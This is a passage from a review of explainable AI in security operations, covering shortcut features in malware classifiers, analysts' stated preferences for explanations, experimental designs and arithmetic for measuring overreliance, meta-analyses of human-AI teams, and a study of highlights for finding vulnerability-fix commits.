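A strange explanation can be useful to a developer. Warnecke and colleagues found that some of the important features in each of their four networks were unrelated to security. For example, the Android network treated a touchscreen, an entry in the app launcher and internet access as signs that an app was harmless, although malicious apps often have them too. Egea and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the influence of the error code EPERM on their vulnerability detector.

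Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, studied shortcuts in malware classifiers more systematically, focusing on packing, which compresses or encrypts a program. Companies use packing to protect their software, but malware is packed more often, so a classifier may learn to detect packing instead of malicious behaviour. Mohammed and Zhang trained classifiers on six mixtures, each with 4,396 malicious and 4,396 harmless files. All the malicious files were packed. The share of harmless files that were packed rose from none in the first mixture to all in the sixth.

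In the first mixture, the most important feature in four of five runs was the string "QQSV". It appeared in 3,018 of the harmless files and fewer than 400 of the malicious ones. Mohammed and Zhang traced it to a sequence of instructions that Microsoft's compiler commonly produces. Packing hides these instructions, so their presence mainly shows that a file isn't packed.

When packed files were added to the harmless group, the classifier relied on another shortcut: fragments of digital certificates, which were more common in harmless files. Certificate data remained important even when every file was packed. Across the experiments, more than 85% of the important features were unrelated to malicious behaviour, and a second type of classifier relied on the same kinds of feature. Balancing the data for packing therefore removed one shortcut, but the classifier still did not learn what malware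 does.

TRUSTEE, the tool behind these findings, is a surrogate method rather than an attribution method. It trains a simple decision tree to imitate the classifier and ranks the features by their importance in the tree. The ranking describes a whole dataset, so a display can't use it to highlight parts of one suspicious file. It also applies to the classifier only as far as the tree behaves the same way.

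The ranking alone would not have exposed the shortcut. Mohammed and Zhang had to find each feature in the files, examine the surrounding bytes and count how often it appeared in each group. None of the six mixtures contained unpacked malware, so the experiments can't show whether the first classifier would let it through. Running that classifier on unpacked malware containing "QQSV" would test this directly.

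## What do analysts say they want from explanations?

Researchers have asked security staff what they want from explanations, mostly in interviews and surveys. These answers are opinions, so they can show what analysts find useful, confusing or missing, but not whether an explanation leads to better decisions.

### What practitioners expect

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners for about an hour each. Only two were security analysts by job title. Seven were managers, and the others were engineers, developers, researchers and a penetration tester. The interviewers described four kinds of explanation and asked whether they would help. The closest to an attribution display was a list of highlighted features. In the example, the model classified a file as malicious because the file contacted servers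 known to belong to attackers.

| Explanation | Expected it to help | Had met it in use | Would use it to check the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 15 | 3 | 7 |
| Confidence | 14 | 7 | 6 |
| Similar examples | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| Highlighted history of the file or address | 16 | 4 | 2 |

At least 12 of the 15 people who expected highlighted features to help had never encountered them in practice. Support for the four kinds of explanation was also so similar that it gives developers little guidance on which to build first. Two participants thought none of the four would meet their needs.

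Ten participants saw explanations as a way to check the model. One developer imagined a security expert looking at the highlights and telling a machine-learning colleague that the network had learned the wrong features. Nine participants wanted to understand the event itself. For example, one manager expected the highlights to show which characteristics to look out for in future.

Using highlights to understand an event is risky if the model relies on a shortcut. For example, the earlier traffic detector relied on source ports, and an analyst who took this as a fact about infected computers would have been wrong.

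Participants also disagreed about confidence scores. One manager liked them because a team could adopt a simple rule, such as investigating by hand whenever confidence is below 70%. A researcher said a figure like 72% makes security people nervous because they want a definite answer.

### What worries them

Some of the practitioners feared that explanations would add to their work. One manager had yet to find a tool whose alerts didn't need investigating. If the analyst has to check the alert anyway, reading the explanation is an extra step unless it shortens the investigation. A developer warned that a badly presented explanation could overload analysts with information.

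A security engineer raised a more serious problem, that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. This is the reverse of overreliance, because the analyst rejects a correct output. A faithful explanation could have the same effect if the model reached the right answer for an odd reason. One analyst suggested warning users that the tool can be wrong and showing them any conflicting signals.

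Suh, Li and colleagues (2024), in *More Questions than Answers?*, encountered several of these problems when they added SHAP and LIME highlights to a tool that judges whether a Python file contains machine-learning code. They demonstrated the tool informally to stakeholders and people similar to the intended analysts. Users welcomed having any explanation at all but found it a burden to go through the highlighted tokens in each file. SHAP sometimes marked a token as strong support for the model's output while LIME marked the same token as strong evidence against it, which confused them.

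Some analysts also expected SHAP and LIME to retrain the classifier and correct its mistakes, which neither method does. But one user asked whether the model should be using words like `def` and `print`, which are common in all kinds of Python files. Questions like this can help a developer find a shortcut the model has learned.

The burden may grow as AI systems combine many alerts into a few cases, because analysts then have fewer items to review but more supporting material to read and verify for each one. The University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes research by Singh, who calls this work "explanation load".

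### Next steps or model internals?

Analysts who must handle an alert quickly often care more about what to do next than about how the model works. Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues (2025) studied this in SOCs in *Survey Perspective*. The second version of their study, which has a new title, combines 248 survey responses with interviews of 24 analysts (nine at Tier 1, 11 at Tier 2 and four at Tier 3). They wanted a short summary, specific evidence such as a known malicious domain, and clear next steps. They rarely mentioned using detailed graphs of feature contributions while handling a live alert.

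Analysts also wanted context. One SOC manager found a confidence of 92% more meaningful if it came with the logs or past incidents behind it. Others wanted to know how important the affected computer was, or whether several alerts belonged to the same attack. Analysts can't answer these questions from an attribution for one alert unless the model received that information.

One manager in Mink and colleagues' study wanted the tool to list which addresses and ports to block. The manager recognised that specific advice is riskier than a general explanation, because following bad advice could make an incident worse. Another manager saw less need for such advice because their SOC already had playbooks of approved responses to particular events. A tool's suggestions might repeat or contradict those playbooks.

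Staff at a Norwegian SOC expressed the strongest demand for information about the model. In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov (2022) interviewed ten people there, who worked as analysts or in supporting roles, and showed them two alerts about reconnaissance, in which an attacker probes a network for ways in. One alert came from a hand-written rule that fires when a single address sends more than 50 packets of a certain type in a second. The other came from a neural network and was shown first without an explanation, then with tables of the three highest-scoring features from LIME and SHAP.

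Most participants already used rule-based alerts and, unsurprisingly, found the one in the study easy to understand. LIME and SHAP drew their attention to features they had ignored before. One person said this sped up their work, but the group as a whole saw no time advantage for either kind of alert. Many wanted to know more about the model than LIME and SHAP showed. Eriksson and Grov had assumed that analysts would prefer a tool that hid such details, and they reconsidered.

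The Norwegian staff and Rastogi and colleagues' interviewees were discussing different situations, which may explain why their answers seem to conflict. The Norwegian staff, most of whom had a master's degree, were examining an unfamiliar kind of alert in an interview. Rastogi and colleagues' interviewees were often describing what they look at first when an alert arrives. The groups also agreed on a good deal. The Norwegian staff wanted alerts they could act on, earlier analyses of similar alerts, and information about which systems were inside the network. They also wanted information about the model, including how well it had performed in the past, which an analyst can use without understanding its internals.

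Job role may explain more of the difference. At Sandia National Laboratories in the US, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, gave 11 working analysts a TreeSHAP display for suspicious files that ranked the ten features with the most influence on the model's output. The analysts who responded to incidents had no interest in validating the model. Nyre-Yu and colleagues then interviewed three people who maintained such models and were interested in validating them. These maintainers considered the model's confidence essential, but the display didn't show it.

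### Short or detailed explanations?

Rastogi and colleagues argue that trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. Their published data do not show the fall. The researchers assigned a level of detail and a trust score to each interview comment, and they print 20 of these comments in a table. Averaging the scores at each level gives:

| Level of detail | Comments | Average trust (out of 10) |
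|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 4.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 6.5 |
| High | 6 | 8.3 |

Trust rises with each level of detail, but Rastogi and colleagues left out some comments to save space, and those may show a decline. The levels also don't clearly measure detail. Praise for a box of immediate actions counts as high detail in some rows, while a complaint that chatbots give generic answers counts as low. The scores may reflect how useful people found a feature rather than how much it explained.

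The survey does little to settle the matter because the study reports almost no figures from its 248 responses. The first version had 236 responses, some of them written by AI and submitted by people. The researchers said they kept only the responses they judged to be written by humans, but did not say how many. In the methods section of the second version, they do not say whether the 248 responses include any written by AI. They also give figures for faster triage with their own proposed interface, but do not say who took part or how they ran the test.

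The evidence against long explanations comes from individual comments. One analyst ignored lengthy explanations during triage, and another said detailed descriptions of the algorithm slowed them down. These remarks are believable, but they don't show how much detail is too much.

A common compromise is to show a summary first and let the analyst open the details. Some of Mink and colleagues' participants asked for explanations on demand. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, a 2026 study with 24 participants, reports similar comments. Analysts in that study called a display that combined several kinds of explanation "layered, not overwhelming". They found written explanations quick to read, though several hesitated to trust them, and they considered a confidence score alone insufficient for ambiguous alerts. With a layered display, the designer must still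 decide what appears first, and an analyst in a hurry may see only that.

### Junior and senior analysts

Experienced analysts told Rastogi and colleagues that basic descriptions of attacks and step-by-step instructions would be more useful to newcomers. One said such a display could talk to junior staff like a colleague. Rastogi and colleagues recommend short summaries for Tier 1, connected accounts of an incident for Tier 2, and details of the model for Tier 3. The last recommendation is based on only four Tier 3 interviews.

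Years of experience may be a poor guide to how well someone will use a tool. In *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools*, Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020) observed six US Navy analysts with between two months and eight years of experience. They built a simulated network of about 1,000 addresses and attacked it while the analysts used two detection tools for 75 minutes each. The analysts thought aloud as they worked, then completed a questionnaire and joined a group discussion.

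The first tool, a commercial malware detector, scored files from 1 to 10. The second, Situ, scored network traffic by how unusual it was. Oesch and colleagues found no link between experience and performance with either tool. With Situ, the analyst with two months' experience correctly identified three of the attackers' actions, while the one with eight years identified two. A study of six people could easily miss a real link, but the result is a reason to let analysts choose the level of detail instead of setting it by job title.

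Analysts at all levels of experience had trouble understanding the scores. The malware detector always reported 100% confidence, which made one analyst ask why anyone should trust it. The researchers explained Situ's scores before the test, yet only one of the six analysts later claimed to understand how the tool calculated them. Some analysts did not understand the difference between unusual and malicious traffic. The analysts' comments were valuable here because they revealed misunderstandings that a designer could correct.

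### Why a preference is weak evidence

The same study shows that people can prefer the tool with which they make more mistakes. Oesch and colleagues counted the positive comments (p) and negative comments (n) about each tool and calculated:

sentiment = (p − n) / (p + n)

About 84% of the comments on overall impressions were positive for Situ (a score of 0.68) and about 70% for the malware detector (0.39). But analysts mistook harmless activity for an attack in an average of 57% of their conclusions with Situ, compared with 28% with the malware detector.

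These figures don't show that Situ was the worse tool, because it reported unusual traffic and left the analyst to decide what it meant, while the malware detector labelled files directly. An analyst who relied on those labels could avoid many mistakes. The analysts liked Situ because it let them look for a wide range of attacker activity, which is a sensible reason but not evidence that their judgements were accurate.

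People also may not use what they expect to use. Nyre-Yu and colleagues assumed that seeing the model's reasons would help with triage, and later called this a false premise. Among cases that went on to further investigation, analysts opened the existing explanation in two of nine before the new display arrived, and opened the new one in two of eight afterwards. Only one of the 11 analysts completed the survey about trust and usefulness.

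Low use doesn't prove that the display was useless, because analysts had to open a separate program and expand a menu to see it, and some had missed the training. But analysts interviewed about a display that is already on the screen don't face these obstacles or a queue of other alerts.

The samples are also small. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* compares its own 25 interviews from 2026 with earlier studies of AI tools in SOCs. None of the earlier studies that give a participant count had more than 21. Eriksson and Grov's participants all came from one SOC, and Mink and colleagues did not recruit in mainland China or the European Economic Area.

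The main difficulty is that analysts often can't tell whether an explanation has misled them, and a larger sample would not fix this. An analyst who dismisses a real attack because of a convincing explanation will probably call it clear and helpful, at least until the attack is discovered.

The features that were new to the Norwegian analysts illustrate this. One of the three in the SHAP table was a "time to live" of 254. The sending computer sets this counter and each router on the way reduces it by one, so the value may reflect the setup of the test network that produced the training data. An analyst could find the feature surprising and start checking it on every alert, even if it had nothing to do with attacks.

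## How can a study show that a display improves judgement?

Analysts often can't tell when an explanation has misled them, so researchers have to check the analysts' decisions against known answers. Researchers also need several comparison groups, because if analysts with a display do better than analysts with no tool, the whole improvement may come from the model's output rather than the display's colours.

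### Five groups

A convincing study would randomly assign people to five groups and give them all the same cases. One group would work without the model, and another would see only the model's output, including its confidence if the real tool shows it. The other three would see the same output with one addition each: static attributions, interactive attributions, or random highlights as a placebo.

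| Groups compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Working alone and output only | The effect of the model's output |
| Output only and static attributions | The total effect of adding highlights |
| Output only and random highlights | The effect of colour that carries no information |
| Random highlights and static attributions | The effect of highlighting these parts and not others |
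| Static and interactive attributions | The effect of the controls |

The placebo matters because highlights can make an output more convincing wherever they fall. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowdworkers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The model was right 87% of the time. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing. Their accuracy was 61.9% when they saw the model's label, and 72.5% when the display also coloured the ten words with the most weight in the model.

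Participants also followed the model more often when the highlights were random. They agreed with it in 73.4% of cases with random highlights and 78.7% with real ones. Someone who followed an 87% accurate model in a randomly chosen 78.7% of cases, and did the opposite in the rest, would be right in 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13, or 71.2%, of cases. The participants' 72.5% is only slightly better, so they gained mainly by following a good model more often and hardly at all by spotting its mistakes.

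A placebo for code would be fairer if it used the same number and strength of colours as the real display and put them on the same kinds of token, such as function calls. Random colours on brackets and semicolons would look absurd to reviewers, who might then ignore them. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a placebo to test whether written explanations worked through their content or simply by adding text. They found that confidence rose because text was present, not because of what it said. Their judges were language models, so the results don't show how people would react. Researchers could run a similar test with people, for example by showing some of them the explanation of a different case.

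A placebo group, which gets empty explanations, can also help show a real benefit. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports that people found empty and useful explanations about equally satisfying but scored higher on a puzzle with the useful ones, a difference that a satisfaction survey alone would not have shown.

The group that works alone is an imperfect control, because the difference between working alone and seeing the output may include an effect of believing that an AI is helping. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people performed better and faster when they believed this, even though the AI was fake and even when the researchers told them to expect poor help. Comparisons between the other four groups largely avoid the problem, because everyone in them knows that a model is involved.

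A study needs fewer participants if each person tries every version of the display, but people carry what they learn and the habits they form into later versions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design that reveals information in stages within one decision, which separates the effect of the prediction from the added effect of the explanation. Such designs often ask people to commit to an answer before they see the model's. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) warns that this may make people less willing to follow the model than they would be in normal use.

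### What overall accuracy hides

When a case has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong output is automatically right. The accuracy of the person and model together is then:

accuracy = P(model right) × P(accept given right) + P(model wrong) × P(reject given wrong)

P stands for probability. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. Without attributions, people accept 95% of its right outputs and 60% of its wrong ones. With attributions, they accept 98% and 80%. For 1,000 cases, this gives:

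| | Without attributions | With attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 855 of 900 | 882 of 900 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 895 (89.5%) | 902 (90.2%) |

With the display, accuracy rises by 0.7 percentage points, and people do slightly better than the model alone. But they catch only 20% of the model's errors, down from 40% without the display, so it makes them worse at their job if the organisation employs them to catch those errors.

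Whether the display raises accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If people behave the same way with a model that is right 80% of the time, accuracy falls from 84% to 82.4%. The two displays produce equal accuracy when the model is right about 87% of the time. A study that reports only accuracy could therefore make the display look helpful or harmful, depending on how many of the model's errors the researchers included.

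*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses another measure, false trust, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. In the example, false trust rises from 60 of 915 (6.6%) to 80 of 962 (8.3%). In the paper's experiment, the AI was right only half the time. False trust was high when explanations gave only reasons for the AI's answer, and lowest when they gave reasons for and against it.

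Other experiments have found similar shifts. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made participants rely on predictions more. Much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, and participants' accuracy did not meaningfully change.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the best-known experiment of this kind, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked 1,626 crowdworkers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. They chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. On beer reviews, the model was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. When people saw the model's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time. With LIME highlights added, they were right 88% of the time, which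 was not a significant change.

Explanations of the model's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the model was right. On the beer reviews and test questions, they tended to lower it when the model was wrong. On the book reviews, people did about 5% better on the model's errors with highlights than with confidence alone. Most of those errors were easy to spot, which may have taught people to be sceptical. Better highlights did not solve the problem, since phrases that one of the researchers picked by hand did no better than LIME's.

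Two features of the experiment may not carry over to security. Bansal and colleagues corrected the model's confidence beforehand so that it matched how often the model was right. If a security tool's confidence is unreliable, it is less useful to analysts, and attributions might add more. Participants also found out after each review whether they had been right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that such feedback helps people learn when to rely on an AI, but an analyst who dismisses a real attack may not find out for months, if ever.

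### Unequal costs and rare attacks

In the worked example, the display prevents 27 wrongful rejections of the model's output but adds 20 wrongful acceptances. This is a small improvement if both mistakes are equally harmful. If a wrongful acceptance is more than 1.35 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection, the display does more harm than good. If it is ten times as harmful, total harm rises from 45 + 600 = 645 units without the display to 18 + 800 = 818 with it.

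The harm from accepting a wrong output also depends on whether it was a false alarm or a missed attack. A study should so report people's errors separately for real attacks and harmless events, as well as for right and wrong outputs.

This matters even more when attacks are rare. Suppose analysts catch 90% of attacks and wrongly escalate 5% of harmless alerts. With a new display, they catch 95% and wrongly escalate 10%. In a test where half the alerts are attacks, accuracy is 92.5% with or without the display. But in a SOC with ten attacks among 100,000 alerts, analysts using the display would catch an extra half an attack on average and wrongly escalate about 5,000 more harmless alerts.

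Researchers have to include more attacks than analysts would see at work, because if only one alert in 10,000 were an attack, most participants would never see one. They then have to recalculate the results for the real rate, which assumes that people behave the same way when attacks are rare. An analyst who has just found attacks in half the test cases may be much more alert than one who has dismissed 500 false alarms in a row, so at least part of the study should have long runs of harmless alerts.

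### Choosing the cases

A study may also contain too few model errors. If a detector is right 95% of the time, a participant who judges 20 cases will see one error on average, which is too few to measure overreliance. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* describes adding cases that the model gets wrong. Using a deliberately worse model instead would produce unrealistic errors and explanations. But participants who notice the extra errors may start to distrust the model, and would then catch more errors than they would at work.

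The labels used as ground truth also have to be reliable. Suppose the model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and 2% of the labels are wrong, spread evenly across the model's right and wrong outputs. Eighteen of its right outputs will then look like errors, and two of its errors will look right. Of the 116 apparent errors, about one in six is a correct output, and the study will count accepting it as over-reliance.

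Bansal and colleagues avoided this by using only unambiguous reviews. For security, researchers could use attacks they staged themselves or vulnerabilities that someone has reproduced. That makes the labels trustworthy but leaves out the ambiguous cases, where analysts may most want help. One solution is to have several experts judge these cases independently and to report those results separately.

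Test cases should also include inputs unlike the training data, since attackers keep changing their methods. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, included such inputs in three prediction tasks. In two, crowdworkers predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of release before trial. In the third, they guessed someone's profession from a short biography. The researchers left younger defendants and shorter biographies out of the training data, then tested people on these cases as well as ones like the training data.

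The models' accuracy was about 7 to 10 percentage points lower on the unfamiliar cases. People with the model's help did worse than the model alone on familiar cases. The gap narrowed on unfamiliar cases, but they never significantly outperformed the model. On one of the defendant tasks, they were less likely to agree with wrong predictions when the defendants were unfamiliar. A study that used only familiar inputs would have missed these differences. In security, such a study might underestimate what analysts contribute when a new kind of malware appears.

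### Do interactive controls help?

Liu and colleagues also compared static with interactive explanations. The static version coloured the important features. In the interactive version, people could change a defendant's age or number of earlier arrests, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed. Some attribution displays offer similar editing.

The interactive version did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, and it did not reduce agreement with wrong predictions. But on both defendant tasks, more people called the help useful when it was interactive. People who used the controls were also more likely to name certain personal characteristics as important to their decisions, such as age in one task and race and sex in the other. Liu and colleagues suggest that the controls may have reinforced existing biases.

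The interactive version also showed the numerical weight of each feature, which the static version hid, so the two groups differed in what they saw as well as in what they could do. A stricter test would show both groups the same information, perhaps by letting the static group watch a recording of someone else's edits. Liu and colleagues also had no group that saw only the prediction, so they couldn't measure what static highlights added.

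In a pilot with 15 people, some ignored the controls unless the researchers prompted them, while others spent a long time on them. The researchers then added an instruction video and a reminder. The main result should include everyone who had the controls, whether or not they used them, because an organisation that buys a tool can't count on its staff using every feature. Comparing people who used the controls with those who didn't would not show whether the controls improve judgement, since people who choose to explore may be more careful anyway.

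### Making people think first

People may gain little from explanations because they don't examine them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people stop and think. They showed 199 crowdworkers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time and explained its suggestions.

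Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after deciding for themselves, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

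Seeing the AI's suggestion immediately raised people's overall accuracy, but they got almost none of the meals right when the AI was wrong. Making people think first recovered about half of that loss, yet overall accuracy barely changed. The reported averages suggest that this was because people who had to think first caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its good advice. On the meals that the AI got right, their accuracy was about 67%, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

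The accuracy formula is also limited for the meal task, because each meal had about ten possible answers and rejecting a wrong suggestion did not guarantee choosing the right one. When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it in 64% of cases and chose a different wrong ingredient in 27%. Similarly, a code reviewer may correctly reject a highlighted line and still fail to find the flaw. For such tasks, the formula should replace P(reject given wrong) with the probability that the person finds the correct answer when the model is wrong.

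People found the designs that made them think to be more complex, and higher trust was associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong. But the experiment had no group that saw suggestions without explanations, so it can't show how much of the overreliance the explanations caused.

### Explanations that people can check

An explanation may help more if it makes the answer easy to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only if they do this, and that whether they faithfully describe the model's reasoning is largely irrelevant. In the paper's example, finding a way through a maze can take a long time, but if the AI draws its path, anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. A person can then accept the good paths quickly and spend time only on the mazes where the AI failed.

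*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) tested explanations using mazes of up to 50 by 50 squares and an AI that was right 80% of the time. Highlighting the AI's path could reduce overreliance, one of the clearest results in favour of explanations. But these highlights differ from most attributions because the path is the proposed solution. Coloured words in a review show what influenced the model, but a reader can't use them to prove whether the review is fake.

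Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and the explanations may not have caused the improvement in those three. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known. The five successes also came from maze and question-answering tasks, which may suit cooperation between people and AI for other reasons.

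Checking can also confirm that something exists but not that it is absent. If a proposed path through a maze crosses a wall, the path is wrong, but the maze may still have a solution. Similarly, a reviewer who finds that a highlighted copy operation is safe has not shown that the rest of the function is safe.

Researchers could test an attribution display by measuring how long people take to confirm or rule out a flaw once they have looked at the highlighted lines. Highlights may help if they lead a reviewer to a line where the flaw is easy to confirm, even though the colours themselves prove nothing. If highlights only make a warning more believable, overreliance is the more likely result.

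### What the combined results show

Experiments differ in their tasks and participants, so several researchers have combined the results in meta-analyses. These usually report Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread of individual results), adjusted slightly for small samples. A g of 0.5 means the averages differ by half a standard deviation.

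The most direct evidence on explanations comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026). Haag combined 27 articles on classification tasks and left out experiments in which the same people tried several versions.

| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations and no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations and AI alone as help | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
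| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Attributions and AI alone as help | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's output. Explanations add little, though the effect of attributions is positive and statistically significant. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment on beer reviews, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about five or six percentage points, so a g of 0.09 would be a gain of about half a point. Haag measured only accuracy, so people could be catching a smaller share of errors despite this small gain.

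Other meta-analyses test whether people working with AI outperform both people alone and AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference. Which of the two was better at the task mattered more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

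One set of experiments used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for three tasks. On one, detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. On another, which used pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, better than either did alone. People who know the subject seem better at deciding when to ignore the model, so a test with crowdworkers may be a poor guide to how experienced analysts would perform.

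The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using an automated system that keeps adding new studies. In October 2026, they combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. Overall, people with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but did not beat the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Crowdworkers benefited less than other participants.

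In the 2026 analysis, however, AI systems that gave explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This is encouraging, but it comes from comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may also have used better models or easier tasks. The gains also include the effect of the AI's answer, because the comparison is with people who had no AI. The analysis excluded simple predictive models, so it offers little evidence about highlights on a malware or vulnerability detector.

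### Time and sample size

A display that improves accuracy may not be worth using if it slows analysts down too much. Suppose an analyst judges 60 alerts an hour and gets 90% right, making 54 correct decisions. With a slower display, the same analyst judges 40 an hour and gets 95% right, making 38. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, sessions with interactive explanations took 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others. A 30-second wait per alert, as in the meal experiment, would add more than eight hours to a queue of 1,000 alerts. A study should therefore time each decision and have some participants work under a realistic time limit.

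Recruiting enough participants is often the hardest requirement to meet. Liu and colleagues calculated that they needed 216 people per group, or 1,296 for each task, to detect a small effect reliably. Few security teams could provide that many analysts.

The sample size a study needs depends heavily on what it measures. In the worked example, an 80% chance of detecting the rise in accuracy from 89.5% to 90.2%, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 29,000 decisions per group. Detecting the fall in the share of errors caught, from 40% to 20%, would require only about 80 wrong outputs per group. If each analyst judged 40 cases and the model was wrong in four of them, the study would need 20 analysts per group, or 100 for all five groups.

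The real number is even higher, because this estimate treats every decision as independent. One careless analyst can miss all four errors, and every analyst can catch the same obvious one. A team that has already decided to use a detector could leave out the group that works without it and assign those analysts to the groups that see its output with and without attributions.

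## Do highlights help people judge code?

The most direct test of highlights on security code found no benefit from them. In *Can Highlighting Help GitHub Maintainers Track Security Fixes?*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked people to find the commit (a recorded change to a program's code) that had fixed a known vulnerability. People chose the right commit more often without highlights, but the experiment was too small to show that highlights do harm.

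### Finding the commit that fixed a flaw

Public databases give each known vulnerability an identifier and a description, and the entry should also link to the fix. Liu and colleagues checked 2,000 vulnerabilities that had this link in GitHub's database and found that only about 30% also had it in the US National Vulnerability Database. A maintainer adding a missing link may have to read dozens of commits, so the researchers trained language models to rank commits by how well they match the description. One model, CodeBERT, ranked the right commit first for about 66% of the vulnerabilities in the test data.

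They then highlighted words in two ways. The first was LIME, which often picked uninformative words such as "are" and "its". The second was a word-frequency method of their own. It considers only words that appear in both the description and the commit, and prefers those that few other commits contain. Part of its score is:

rarity = log₂(candidate commits / candidate commits containing the word) − 1

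Negative values count as zero. If 5 of 40 candidates contain "rpc", its rarity is log₂(8) − 1 = 2. If 30 of them contain the project's name, the rarity is 0 and the name gets no highlight.

The word-frequency method doesn't use the model, yet it beat LIME on sufficiency, the test that keeps only the highlighted words. With LIME's highlights in the code, the test changed whether CodeBERT's top choice was correct for 48% of vulnerabilities, compared with 41% for the word-frequency method. This is probably because a model trained to match descriptions with fixes relies partly on shared words. The researchers had also used word frequency to pick the 64-token piece of each code change that the model received. The result shows that keeping these words often preserves the model's ranking, but not that the method explains how the model works.

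In the first test with people, two annotators chose between two commits for each of 100 vulnerabilities. Their accuracy was 0.92 with the word-frequency highlights and 0.93 with the LIME highlights, but they rated the word-frequency highlights as more helpful (2.40 against 2.08 on a scale from 1 to 3). Every case had highlights, so the ratings can't show that either method was better than plain code.

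The second test was harder and included cases without highlights. Three annotators worked through 50 vulnerabilities with four commits each, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25. They first chose from the code alone, then saw the commit messages and could change their answers, but they never saw the model's ranking.

| Highlights | Accuracy with code only | Accuracy with commit message |
|---|---|---|
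| None | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Word frequency | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The word-frequency method had better ratings and sufficiency than LIME, but it was less accurate before people could read the messages and no more accurate once they could.

### Could the difference be chance?

With the messages visible, accuracy was ten percentage points higher without highlights. The published percentages fit 50 judgements per condition, which gives a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of:

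√(0.76 × 0.24 / 50 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 50) ≈ 0.078

The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the highlights runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 5. Detecting a ten-point difference reliably would take about 240 judgements per condition.

The largest gap, 18 points for the word-frequency method with code only, has an interval of about 1 to 35 points. The interval just excludes zero, but this gap is the most extreme of four comparisons with plain code, and one such result can easily occur by chance. The intervals are also calculated as if the judgements were independent, although the same three people made all of them.

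The differences between those three people matter a great deal. The percentages imply the following numbers of correct answers with the messages visible:

| Annotator | No highlights | LIME | Word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 of 17 | 13 of 18 | 15 of 15 |
| 2 | 21 of 23 | 10 of 11 | 7 of 16 |
| 3 | 8 of 10 | 15 of 21 | 16 of 19 |

Annotator 2 did very badly with the word-frequency highlights and very well otherwise. Without this person, accuracy would be 91% with word-frequency highlights, 81% with no highlights and 72% with LIME, so the word-frequency method would rank first.

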